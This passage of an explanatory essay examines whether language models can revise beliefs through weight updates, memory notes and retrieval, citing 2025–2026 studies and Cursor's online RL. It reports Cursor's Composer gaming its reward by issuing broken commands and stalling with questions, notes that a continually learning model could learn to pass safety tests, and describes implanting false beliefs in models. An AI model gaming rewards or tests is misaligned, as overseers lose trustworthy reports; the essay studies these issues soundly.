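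Tsvilodub and colleagues also transferred the activity that represented these beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model to the copy trained on correct answers. That copy's recommendations improved but remained worse than the Bayesian-trained model's, so the Bayesian training had changed both the beliefs the model formed and how it used them. Inserting a belief about the user only partly controlled what the model recommended, so even the Bayesian-trained model was not a complete Bayesian reasoner.

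These experiments show that the skill extends beyond the exact training task, but not that it extends to every argument. None tested whether a model would accept surprising news from after its training data ends. The balanced Llama would probably struggle with that, because it chose between answers based on which one it already rated as more likely. It would also need to learn to recognize when its estimates of what is likely are out of date.

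## Would a model whose weights kept changing be less stubborn?

The fourth prediction is that models whose weights keep changing will revise their beliefs better than frozen models that read the same evidence. Most results so far go against it. After a weight update, a model can often recite a new fact but not use it, and it may lose unrelated knowledge. Training can also entrench a belief so firmly that the model argues with anyone who corrects it. But some kinds of weight update, including several from 2026, have worked better than putting the evidence in the model's context.

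Most of these experiments change the weights between tasks or batches of news, not after each message in an argument with a user. They therefore test whether a model can take in evidence through its weights at all, which it would have to do before anyone could persuade it that way.

### Ways to change the weights

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new material, such as recent news or examples of good answers. A developer can adjust every weight or train only a LoRA adapter, which adds a small correction to each original matrix W:

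W′ = W + αBA.

Here α is a scaling factor, and B and A are matrices with far fewer entries than W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has almost 17 million entries. An adapter with eight columns in B and eight rows in A has 65,536.

Fact-editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT are designed to change one belief at a time by finding where the network stores an association, such as the link between a country and its capital, and overwriting it.

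In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. One copy answers questions with a document in its context, and another copy, which can't see the document, learns to give the same answers. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the goal as finding new weights θ′ that minimise

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) ),

where c is the document, x is a question, y is an answer, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the distance reached zero, the model would answer as if it were still reading the document.

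Online reinforcement learning changes a model's weights according to how well its own attempts score. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the first more likely. If all four are wrong, none beats the average, so GRPO doesn't make any of them more likely.

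Test-time training updates weights while the model reads. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, found a way to add it to an ordinary transformer. They let the last matrix of the feedforward network change and keep the layer's other weights fixed. The model works through the text in chunks:

1. It processes a chunk, ideally of 512 to 1,024 tokens, with the matrix as it stands.
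2. For each token in the chunk, it takes the vector z that entered the matrix and a target vector v that represents what came next, and adds ηvzᵀ to the matrix.
3. It processes the next chunk with the updated matrix.

Suppose a chunk contains the headline "Mill Road bridge closed". For "bridge", v represents "closed". If "bridge" comes up in a later chunk and produces a vector z′ similar to z, the update adds η(z · z′)v to the output, which makes "closed" more likely. If η = 0.1 and both vectors are (1, 2), the update adds 0.5v. If z′ is at right angles to z, the update adds nothing.

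Attention without the softmax builds a temporary matrix from keys and values, using almost the same arithmetic as a weight update, so changing the weights and reading the context are more alike here than they sound. Feng and colleagues' method improved a 4-billion-parameter model's performance on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, after some further training to prepare the model for the method.

To avoid a new round of training for each document, Charakorn and colleagues trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to read a document and produce a LoRA adapter for it in under a second. On SQuAD, a standard reading comprehension test, a small Google model with the adapter and no document achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the document in its context. The hypernetwork also worked on texts far longer than the model's 8,000-token context window. It could store a four-digit number hidden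 in 40,000 tokens of filler.

Developers can now make adapters of this kind for much bigger models. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that makes them for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. With an adapter and nothing in its context, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the next tokens in documents it had never seen, about 22 percentage points more than without an adapter. This test measures recall of the text, and the hypernetwork's developers have not yet tested the adapters on real tasks.

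### Why new learning can destroy old learning

A network uses the same weights for many things, so a change that helps with one can harm another. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on something new sharply reduces performance on something the network learned earlier.

A network with two weights is enough to show how learning a new answer can spoil an old one. Suppose the network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its weights are (1, 0), so it correctly answers 1 for the input (1, 0). It is then trained to answer 3 for the input (1, 1). It currently answers 1, an error of 2. A step of gradient descent with a learning rate of ½ adds ½ × 2 × (1, 1) to the weights, which makes them (2, 1). The network now answers the new input correctly, but it answers 2 for the old input instead of 1. The weights (1, 2) would have answered both correctly, and training would have moved towards them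 if it had kept including the old example.

That kind of practice is a standard remedy. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, also describe methods that penalise changes to important weights, steer updates away from directions that would harm performance on earlier tasks, or give new tasks their own part of the network. They add that models tend to forget less when they learn from their own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, than when they imitate text from elsewhere.

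All of these methods trade off stability (keeping what the model has learned) against plasticity (its ability to learn more). While too much plasticity makes a model forget, a model with too much stability has trouble learning new information, so it would look stubborn to users even though its weights were never frozen.

### Eight methods compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off. Two of the methods change only the prompt.

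| Method | What changes | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompt | Rewrites its instructions and keeps the versions that score best |
| ACE | Prompt | Adds, keeps or deletes entries in a playbook |
| SFT | All weights | Imitates correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights | Self-distillation, with the model from the previous stage as teacher |
| GRPO | All weights | Reinforces its better attempts |
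| SDPO | All weights | Learns which of its previous version's answers to prefer |
| Cartridges | A small added component | Imitates a teacher |
| In-Place TTT | Part of some layers | Updates as it reads, then resets for the next input |

In the first experiment, the model learned three unrelated subjects in turn from 500 examples each: using software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. GEPA learned fastest. Its finance score rose by almost 40% during that stage, then fell nearly all the way back once training moved on to biology. ACE also lost much of its gain. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three subjects. Cartridges and In-Place TTT forgot less than the prompt methods but learned little.

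The second experiment comes closest to testing a change of mind. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 to find facts that had changed, then taught the model 500 of them at each of three stages. They also tested the model on facts that had not changed. They scored answers with F1, which measures overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

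SDFT, the best method in the first experiment, learned the changes poorly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers attribute both problems to the pull towards the model's previous version, which had helped it keep its skills. GRPO did best of the methods that change weights. It stayed above the original model, by 1.6 points on average and 6.2 at its peak, without the usual loss of unchanged facts.

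The researchers conclude that online reinforcement learning adapts best to new facts, but this depends on counting what a method preserves as well as what it learns. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Even 0.24 is low, so none of the methods kept the model properly up to date.

In the third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Any one report reveals very little about this, and the model started at about 50% accuracy. With SDFT, accuracy on later years rose to about 62%. The prompt methods failed to predict later years, and GRPO got worse on both earlier and later years. GRPO can reinforce wrong answers when rewards are mostly noise.

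The fourth experiment used chains of actions in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. On three-step chains, an ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate from zero to 40%. Both gains were smaller on longer chains.

Some of this evidence supports letting the weights keep changing. GEPA's new skill disappeared at the next stage, while SDFT kept three skills and found a pattern in the company reports that the prompts missed. The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough in most settings. But GEPA, which changes no weights, learned the changed facts best, while SDFT struggled to replace outdated facts even though it changed every weight. For that kind of revision, how the method learned mattered more than whether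 the weights could change.

GRPO's success also depended on a program that scored the model's answers against the correct ones. A user who objects to a claim provides no such score, and many objections are wrong. If a developer rewarded a model whenever users seemed satisfied, the model could become more sycophantic instead of improving its judgement.

All these results come from one small model, except the Gmail result, which used a larger one. The researchers warn against treating them as a final ranking. Sutton could also argue that these methods add learning to a model after its main training is over, whereas he wants a system that never stops forming new concepts.

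### Reciting a fact and using it

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, looked more closely at what a weight update does to a belief. They invented 1,000 plausible changes to facts about real people, companies, laws and other subjects, and checked that two small models accepted the old fact and rejected the new one. GPT-4o wrote five news articles about each change. Li and Goyal mixed these with real news and trained the models further on the whole collection, about 56 million tokens.

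Then they asked direct questions, which test whether the model remembers the change, and indirect questions, which test whether it can reason from it. In their example, a model learns that the clothing chain H&M has left Russia, but still recommends H&M to someone who wants to shop in Moscow. Every method of continued training scored below 2% on the indirect questions. The models had learned sentences about the change but still gave advice based on the old fact.

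Li and Goyal suspect that the wording of a question determines which fact the model recalls. It may recall the closure when the question reads like a news report, and the shops when it reads like an advertisement. So during training, they put some of the model's own older statements about each subject before the new articles. This improved answers to direct questions by up to 25.4%, but the model still did poorly on indirect ones.

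A model that learned about a closed bridge this way might report the closure correctly and then still send a driver over the bridge. Whether it has changed its mind depends on whether we judge it by what it says or by what it does.

Models often use information much better when it is in their context than when they have been fine-tuned on it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". With the whole collection in its context, the model could nearly always name the celebrity from the description. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, it almost never could, although it had learned to give the description from the name.

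The effect was similar but weaker with invented words. A model that has learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" should be able to say that glon are less dangerous than femp, and models did this better when the statement was in their context than when they had been fine-tuned on it. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge, perhaps because other sentences hinted at the answer. Neither approach worked well for categories about which the model had learned only one fact.

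Lampinen and colleagues improved the training by having a model read the material in its context and write out what followed from it, then training on those conclusions as well. This closed the gap on the celebrity examples and sometimes worked better than giving the model the material in context. The weights could hold the information in a usable form, but only after a model had worked out the consequences in context.

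*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) found much the same with 75 invented news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, so the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters usually answered well with the news in context and badly after fine-tuning on it. When trained on questions and answers they had written about the news, the larger models came close to their in-context scores in mathematics and coding.

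Another of Park and colleagues' findings would matter for a chatbot that trained on its conversations. When they put the news item before the practice questions during training, the model learned almost nothing. They think this is because a model that has just read the news makes few prediction errors about it, which leaves training with little to correct. In a conversation, any discussion of a user's correction also comes after it, so training on the raw transcript might teach the model little.

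They also found that updating a model's weights sometimes made it worse at using the news when the news was in its context, even as it got better at answering from its weights. This didn't happen in every run, and longer training often reversed it.

### When new facts contradict old ones

To accept a correction, a model has to replace something it already believes, which seems to be harder for a network than learning something new. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) tested the difference on GPT-2 and GPT-J, small models from before the chatbot era. The researchers taught a model 2,000 facts, then 1,000 more on unrelated subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning left about 93% of the original facts intact, and restricting the update to rarely used parts of the network raised that to more than 98%.

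They then trained the model on 1,000 statements that contradicted the second group. The model also lost much of the first group, although none of the new statements contradicted it. Choosing different parts of the network to update didn't prevent this. Even 10 to 100 contradictory statements reduced accuracy on the unrelated facts to below 60%.

If larger models behave the same way, a chatbot that updated its weights whenever a user contradicted it could quickly ruin its knowledge. Some resistance to contradiction would then protect the model. But Clemente and colleagues acknowledge that their simple statements leave out most of what makes real knowledge complicated, and that the damage is hard to track in a much larger model.

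They suggest that overwriting old facts may be the wrong goal. When astronomers stopped calling Pluto a planet, people remembered the old classification and learned that it had applied until 2006. A model could likewise check whether new information conflicts with what it knows, then store both versions with their dates. The check looks feasible, since a simple classifier sorted facts into new, familiar and contradictory with about 95% accuracy, using the network's activations and the weight changes the network was about to make.

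Thede, Roth and colleagues tested updates on a more realistic scale in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025). Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has 506,035 questions based on additions and changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They applied the updates in sequence to five open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which stores edited copies of some weights separately and uses them when they seem relevant, lasted longer. But its accuracy on the new facts declined steadily over the first 10,000 edits, until it was no better than the unedited model's. LoRA fine-tuning worked well for about 100,000 updates before it too declined. Blending each new adapter with the earlier ones kept it stable to the end.

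A system with frozen weights did best, beating weight updates at remembering individual changes. It stored the questions and answers, looked up the two closest matches to each new question and put them in the model's context. It was almost perfect on questions it had stored and scored 79% when they were reworded. It helped little with questions that required two facts, because it found both only about 10% of the time, and the models often failed to combine them even then.

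### How firmly a model holds a trained belief

A belief isn't much use if the model drops it at the first objection or if no evidence can change it. *Believe It or Not* compares how firmly Llama 3.3 70B believed 24 false claims after three kinds of treatment. The claims ranged from plausible events to the idea that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers gave the model the most convincing of 20 system prompts, edited its weights with AlphaEdit, or trained it on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true.

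They first checked whether the model used each belief without being reminded of it. To test the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The prompted model and the document-trained model both applied their false beliefs widely. The edited model mostly did not, although its weights had changed too.

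The differences were larger when the researchers challenged the models' beliefs. They told the model that someone had trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a passage that contained the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted model often gave up its belief, and the edited model did poorly throughout. The document-trained model usually kept its belief and tried to convince Claude, citing details from the invented documents. In a related test on a reasoning model, thinking for longer made almost no difference.

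The trained belief was weaker when it contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. In a smaller Llama model, a classifier trained to detect implanted falsehoods from the model's activations caught most of them, but it couldn't distinguish the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events, from real knowledge.

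These results count against the fourth prediction. Claude was right in these debates, and the model whose weights had changed kept its false belief. The prompted model's change of position is easier to defend, because its weights still held the true fact and Claude gave good reasons to return to it. Changing the weights makes a belief firmer whether or not the belief is true. If the new information had been true, that firmness would have been welcome, since users also complain about models that accept a correction and then go back on it.

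With the right training, a model can also believe claims in its context more firmly. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, each with the claim in a marked place in the prompt. They then put new claims there without updating the weights. Before this training, the model treated such claims as its own knowledge in 9% of its answers to simple questions. That rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

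When a user asked whether the model was sure and then cited authorities against it, these beliefs survived more often than ordinary prompted beliefs but less often than beliefs from training on the specific claim. However, models trained on a single false claim also became much worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model that read its claims from the prompt kept most of that ability.

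### Where weight updates do better

The best evidence for the fourth prediction comes from agents that learn from criticism. In *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model attempted tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After each failure, a supervisor model explained what had gone wrong. A hypernetwork turned the explanation into a LoRA adapter, and the agent tried again without the explanation in its context.

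This method beat Reflexion, which leaves the criticism in the context, by 13.9% on ALFWorld and 18.2% on WebShop. It also beat GRPO, by 8.7% and 4.8%. Wen and colleagues then ran a closer comparison on tasks that both approaches had failed at first, giving the agent the same criticism either as a weight update or as text. The weight update guided the agent better. When the agent was given the text, it often failed to follow the advice, whether or not the advice was good.

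The frozen-weights explanation predicts this pattern, but part of the advantage may come from practice. Wen and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on successful attempts, so it had learned to turn criticism into better behaviour, whereas the agent that read the criticism had no such training. Klissarov and colleagues showed that practice with a teacher's hints can make a model better at using them in context. A fair test would give both agents the same amount of practice.

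Each adapter is also temporary. The system keeps the recent criticism as text, and before each attempt it generates a new adapter from that text and discards the old one. The original weights stay fixed. Wen and colleagues did find that merging adapters could carry some of the improvement over to new tasks. But the criticism was about how to complete a task, not whether a disputed claim was true.

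*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with facts. Developers often release models in a compressed form that rounds each weight to one of 16 values. Liu and colleagues changed each weight only within the range that rounds to the same value, so that anyone could recover the original release exactly. Their models learned 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. For all but the three largest models, they had checked beforehand that the facts were missing.

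The models could also combine facts learned from separate sentences, which Li and Goyal's models almost never did. One likely reason is that these facts were simply new to the models, while Li and Goyal's contradicted what their models had already learned. Clemente and colleagues' experiments suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

Liu and colleagues then taught models six sets of facts in a row. In a small model, recall of the first set fell to 19.3% of its original level after five more updates, but practising a sample of earlier material each time raised that to 84.8%. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same kind of practice kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But it learned less and less from each new set, even though its weights were still changing. Its score on newly taught material fell by about half over the sequence, from 0.761 to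 0.376 in one run and from 0.818 to 0.447 in another.

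## What is left of a revised belief when the conversation ends?

When a model with frozen weights changes its mind, the new belief depends on the text in its context and disappears when that text does. A weight update outlasts the text that prompted it. The frozen-weights argument is therefore much stronger as an explanation of why revised beliefs don't last beyond a conversation than of why models fail to revise them during one.

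### A correction from Monday to Tuesday

On Monday morning in the bridge example, a user shows a chatbot a council notice that the Mill Road bridge has closed. The chatbot avoids the bridge for as long as the notice stays in its context.

By the afternoon the conversation may have outgrown the context window. Many products then compact it, which means that the model writes a summary and the software replaces the older messages with it. If the summary leaves out the bridge closure, the model may send the user over the bridge later in the same conversation. *Learning on the Job* cites work by Zahn and Chana (2026) in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped rules that the model was supposed to follow. If a second round lost facts at the same rate, 16% of the original facts would remain (0.4 × 0.4), though a summary of a summary may well lose less.

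Tuesday's new conversation doesn't include the notice, so the model returns to its original belief about the bridge unless another part of the system kept a record.

### Patel's complaint

Patel defended in-context learning against Sutton, but he also complained about what happens after a conversation ends. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he said he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to help produce his show, using models to tidy up transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models' work 5 out of 10, but it bothered him more that they never improved, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves.

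The models did improve within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model, its next suggestions were good. By the end of the session, the model had lost its understanding of his style.

He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No student would learn to play from the instructions, however good they became. He was also dissatisfied with compaction, because the summary sometimes left out the reason for an improvement that he and Claude Code had worked out together, and Claude Code would then undo it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work.

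Commenters disagreed about how hard the problem is. A writer of the scenario *AI 2027* put the same milestone at the end of 2028 because he expected AI to speed up the research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but these are differences of degree. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use.

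Patel's model changed its approach after one example, sooner than many human writers would have. His essay is about whether models retain such changes, and it counts against the idea that frozen weights prevent a model from changing its mind during a conversation.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, compares chatbots to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead. The comparison also illustrates a risk, since Leonard has to trust notes he can't remember writing.

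### Would a longer context be enough?

One reply to Patel is that a model wouldn't need to remember a conversation if the conversation never had to end. Epoch AI, a research group, worked out how much experience a context could hold. If an agent records its screen twice a second at 250 tokens per image, it uses 500 tokens a second:

- 1 million tokens hold about half an hour of work.
- 10 million hold nearly six hours.
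- 10 billion hold about eight months.

Text takes far less room. Epoch AI estimates that an office worker reads about 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000 or so, or roughly 35 million a year in total. The largest context windows in common use hold one or two million tokens, but Epoch AI found that context lengths had been growing about thirtyfold a year.

Cost is one obstacle. Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was so expensive to run. Epoch AI also concedes that models can become incoherent long before their windows are full, and can keep returning to old mistakes until users give up and start a new chat. A conversation that never ended would keep every wrong answer the model had given along with the correction about the bridge.

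Capacity matters much more for skills than for facts. A note such as "Mill Road bridge closed, council notice, 3 March" takes about 20 tokens, so a million-token window could hold 50,000 notes of that length. Patel's taste in paragraphs is harder to write down. Epoch AI suggests two methods that leave the weights frozen. A model could use its idle time to study its recent work and connect what it finds, or it could store experience as the keys and values that attention computes instead of as prose.

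### How a note carries a correction forward

Most chatbots with a memory feature use something simpler, a store of short notes. If there are too many notes to put into every new conversation, the software fetches a few that seem relevant. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and also use it for documents and web pages. Typically a small network turns the user's question and every stored passage into vectors, and the software picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.

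For a correction to outlast the conversation, the system has to save it, fetch it at the right time and use it properly. If it does these 90%, 80% and 75% of the time (invented figures), the correction takes effect in only 54% of the later cases where it matters (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75), even though each step usually works.

Fetching is hardest when a question doesn't mention the corrected fact. "What's the quickest way to the station?" contains neither "bridge" nor "Mill Road", so the note about the closure may rank below notes about trains. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a 2026 benchmark that includes this problem. Its software automatically builds tests from three kinds of change: news events, changes to open-source programming tools, and the changing histories of individual users. The questions test six abilities:

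- learning a new fact;
- replacing an outdated one;
- working out what an indirect reference means;
- combining new facts with old knowledge;
- bringing up a fact that is relevant but that nobody has mentioned;
- recognising what the system doesn't know.

Both retrieval and further training failed in systematic ways on these tests.

*ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tested 17 models on whether past experience changed their behaviour without a reminder. None scored above 66% overall. They did much better at developing a preference (75.0%) than at learning to hold back (17.6%), as a model must when an action has repeatedly failed.

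### When the note is out of date

A store that keeps every correction will eventually contain some that are wrong. If the bridge reopens in June, the March note will still be there and will still match questions about the bridge.

In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) tested how well models keep track of facts that change repeatedly. They collected 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025 in ten areas, including politics, sport and company leadership. The world's richest person, for example, was Elon Musk on 1 January 2024, Bernard Arnault on 28 January, Jeff Bezos on 5 March, Arnault again on 2 April and Musk again on 8 June. All the models' training data ended before 2024.

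Of the questions, 111 were about events before 2024, 513 needed one dated fact, 218 needed several facts about the same subject, and 59 needed facts about different subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. LoRA and WISE changed the model's weights, retrieval put the four closest facts into its context, and Chronos is a retrieval system that Liu and colleagues designed.

| System | Before 2024 | One fact | Same subject, several facts | Different subjects |
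|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 61.3 | 14.8 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o, retrieval | 9.9 | 86.7 | 50.5 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4o, Chronos | 64.0 | 96.3 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Llama, WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Llama, LoRA | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama, retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 |

Retrieval supplied new facts better than either weight update. After WISE edited Llama's weights, the model named Musk as the richest person on all five dates, so later edits had apparently overwritten earlier ones.

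The instructions explain much of the collapse on older questions. They limited GPT-4o to the retrieved facts, which all dated from 2024 or later, so it wasn't supposed to use the older knowledge still in its weights. Chronos has the model write down what it remembers about the period in question and adds this to the retrieved facts. When Liu and colleagues removed that step, the score on older questions fell from 64.0% to 6.3%.

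Chronos also takes dates into account when it chooses what to fetch. Each fact's score is

0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × exp(−days / 180),

where "days" is how far the fact's date lies outside the period in the question. Suppose a user asks whether the bridge is open today. A year-old note about the closure has a similarity of 0.9, and this morning's note about the reopening has 0.8. By similarity alone the old note would come first. With dates included, the old note scores about 0.71 and the new one 0.85. Chronos then puts the facts it has found in chronological order, so that the model can see which came last.

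The three models that Liu and colleagues tested were all old by 2026, and a newer one might sort out conflicting dates without this help. But if the notes had no dates, a newer model would still have to decide which note to believe.

### When the model has the note and still gets it wrong

*Learning on the Job* tracked corrections over repeated attempts at the same work. Its agents played bank employees who dealt with simulated customers. Across 97 tasks, they had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 documents. A program checked whether the agent had left the customer's account in the right state.

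Each agent attempted every task four times, always in a new conversation and with frozen weights. Some agents had a memory store, which started empty. After each attempt, the agent found out whether it had succeeded and wrote a short rule for next time, such as what to do when a customer asks for a particular kind of card. In one version the result was its only feedback, while in another it also saw the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed.

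| Agent | Successful attempts (%) | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4 | 13 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3 | 16 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0 | 32 |
| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's notes | 28.9 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's notes | 31.4 | 46 |

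With a memory of corrections, Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on its first attempt and 48 on its fourth. Without that memory, its results stayed about the same. Corrections can therefore carry over from one conversation to the next in a frozen model, and even transfer to a different model.

Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. With corrections, it solved 22 of these but failed the other 62 on all four attempts, although it had seen the correct actions three times before the last attempt. After solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. Even when the benchmark's designers put all the necessary documents in the prompt, so no agent had to search, the best models succeeded about 40% of the time.

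The notes also didn't help much with new tasks. The agents went through all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so the store already held dozens of lessons by the later tasks of the first round. First-round results were still about the same as without memory, which the researchers attribute to the tasks mostly depending on separate rules. Adding a lesson to the store, like training it into the weights, doesn't guarantee that the model also learns what is related to it.

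The feedback was always correct, whereas real customers' feedback sometimes isn't. The researchers also work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. *MemoryBench* (2025) used a language model to simulate users' feedback and found that existing memory systems were far from using that feedback well.

A model may also fetch a note, understand it and not believe it. In the earlier example of a surprising event, the model started at odds of 1,000 to 1 against, and a user's word and a search result brought it to 97%. Suppose it saves a note saying that it checked and the event happened. In the next conversation it starts at 1,000 to 1 against again, with only the note as evidence. If it trusts the note as much as the original search result, which was 10,000 times as likely to exist if the event was real as if it wasn't, it reaches 91%. But a note might record something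 a previous user made up. If the model considers the note only 100 times as likely, it reaches 9% and denies the event again. If the note includes the source and the date, the model can check them.

### Why developers freeze models anyway

Developers could avoid some of these problems by letting the weights learn from users. They have several reasons not to.

The simplest reason is that one set of weights serves everyone. A company can process many users' requests together on the same chips because they all need the same calculations. If one user's correction changed those weights, it would change them for everybody, including people in other towns whose own Mill Road bridge is open. Private information might also end up in answers to strangers. Separate LoRA adapters would keep users apart, and each needs only about as much storage as a short phone video, according to Transformer. But the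 company would still have to train, load and test millions of them.

Safety researchers stress that freezing a model's weights keeps its test results valid. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Testers might spend weeks checking whether a model will help with a biological weapon, and their report stays valid because users get the same model. If the weights kept changing, the report would no longer apply to the model in use. Constant testing might not solve this, because the model could learn from the tests how to pass them.

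Users could also corrupt a model that learned from them. Some would do it deliberately, for instance by teaching it racist answers. The Oxford researchers describe how it could happen without bad intent. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who argue with a refusal have a legitimate reason (again an invented figure). A model that learns from user satisfaction will be rewarded nearly every time it gives in, and it will start giving in to the other five as well. It could lose true beliefs in the same way, since agreeing with a mistaken user often ends the argument pleasantly.

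Notes are easier to repair than a network's weights. A developer or user who finds a false note can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from the weights. A frozen model loses corrections easily, which also makes bad corrections easy to undo.

### Products whose weights learn from use

The clearest exceptions are coding products from Cursor. Its autocomplete model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how it learns from whether people accept the suggestions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

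0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should speak up only when p is above 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated version and collect the data for the next one. One version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Cursor does something similar with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens from real use, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the result before release. In a comparison among real users, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

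Composer also learned to cheat. Training at first ignored any attempt that included an invalid command, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers caught both tricks and changed the rewards. This is a mild case of what the Oxford researchers fear, and it happened while Cursor was watching for it.

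Cursor pools its users' data, and Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in each cycle, so one programmer's rejection has almost no effect. The rewards also measure whether people keep a suggestion rather than whether a claim is true. Each version stays unchanged while people use it, though only for a few hours.

There is little evidence about other products. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI acquired Cursor and trained its Grok 4.5 model "alongside" Cursor, which doesn't establish that Grok learns from its users in the same way. Musk had promised weekly improvements to an earlier Grok, and Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a retailer's blog post, inferred that the model was learning continuously. But a company can also release weekly improvements by training each new version separately.

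Leading researchers have been more optimistic than this record would suggest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might prove easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Karpathy thought the field was a handful of major papers away from one. Google's researchers have published designs in which part of the network keeps learning during use, though Ali Behrouz, who led one of them, doubted that it would be enough. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were spending heavily to train models in specific skills before release, such as using a web browser or Excel. He thought this made little sense if a model that could learn like a person was close.

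### Does a restored correction count as a lasting belief?

Suppose the memory system works. Every new conversation begins with a dated note about the bridge, and the model avoids it each time.

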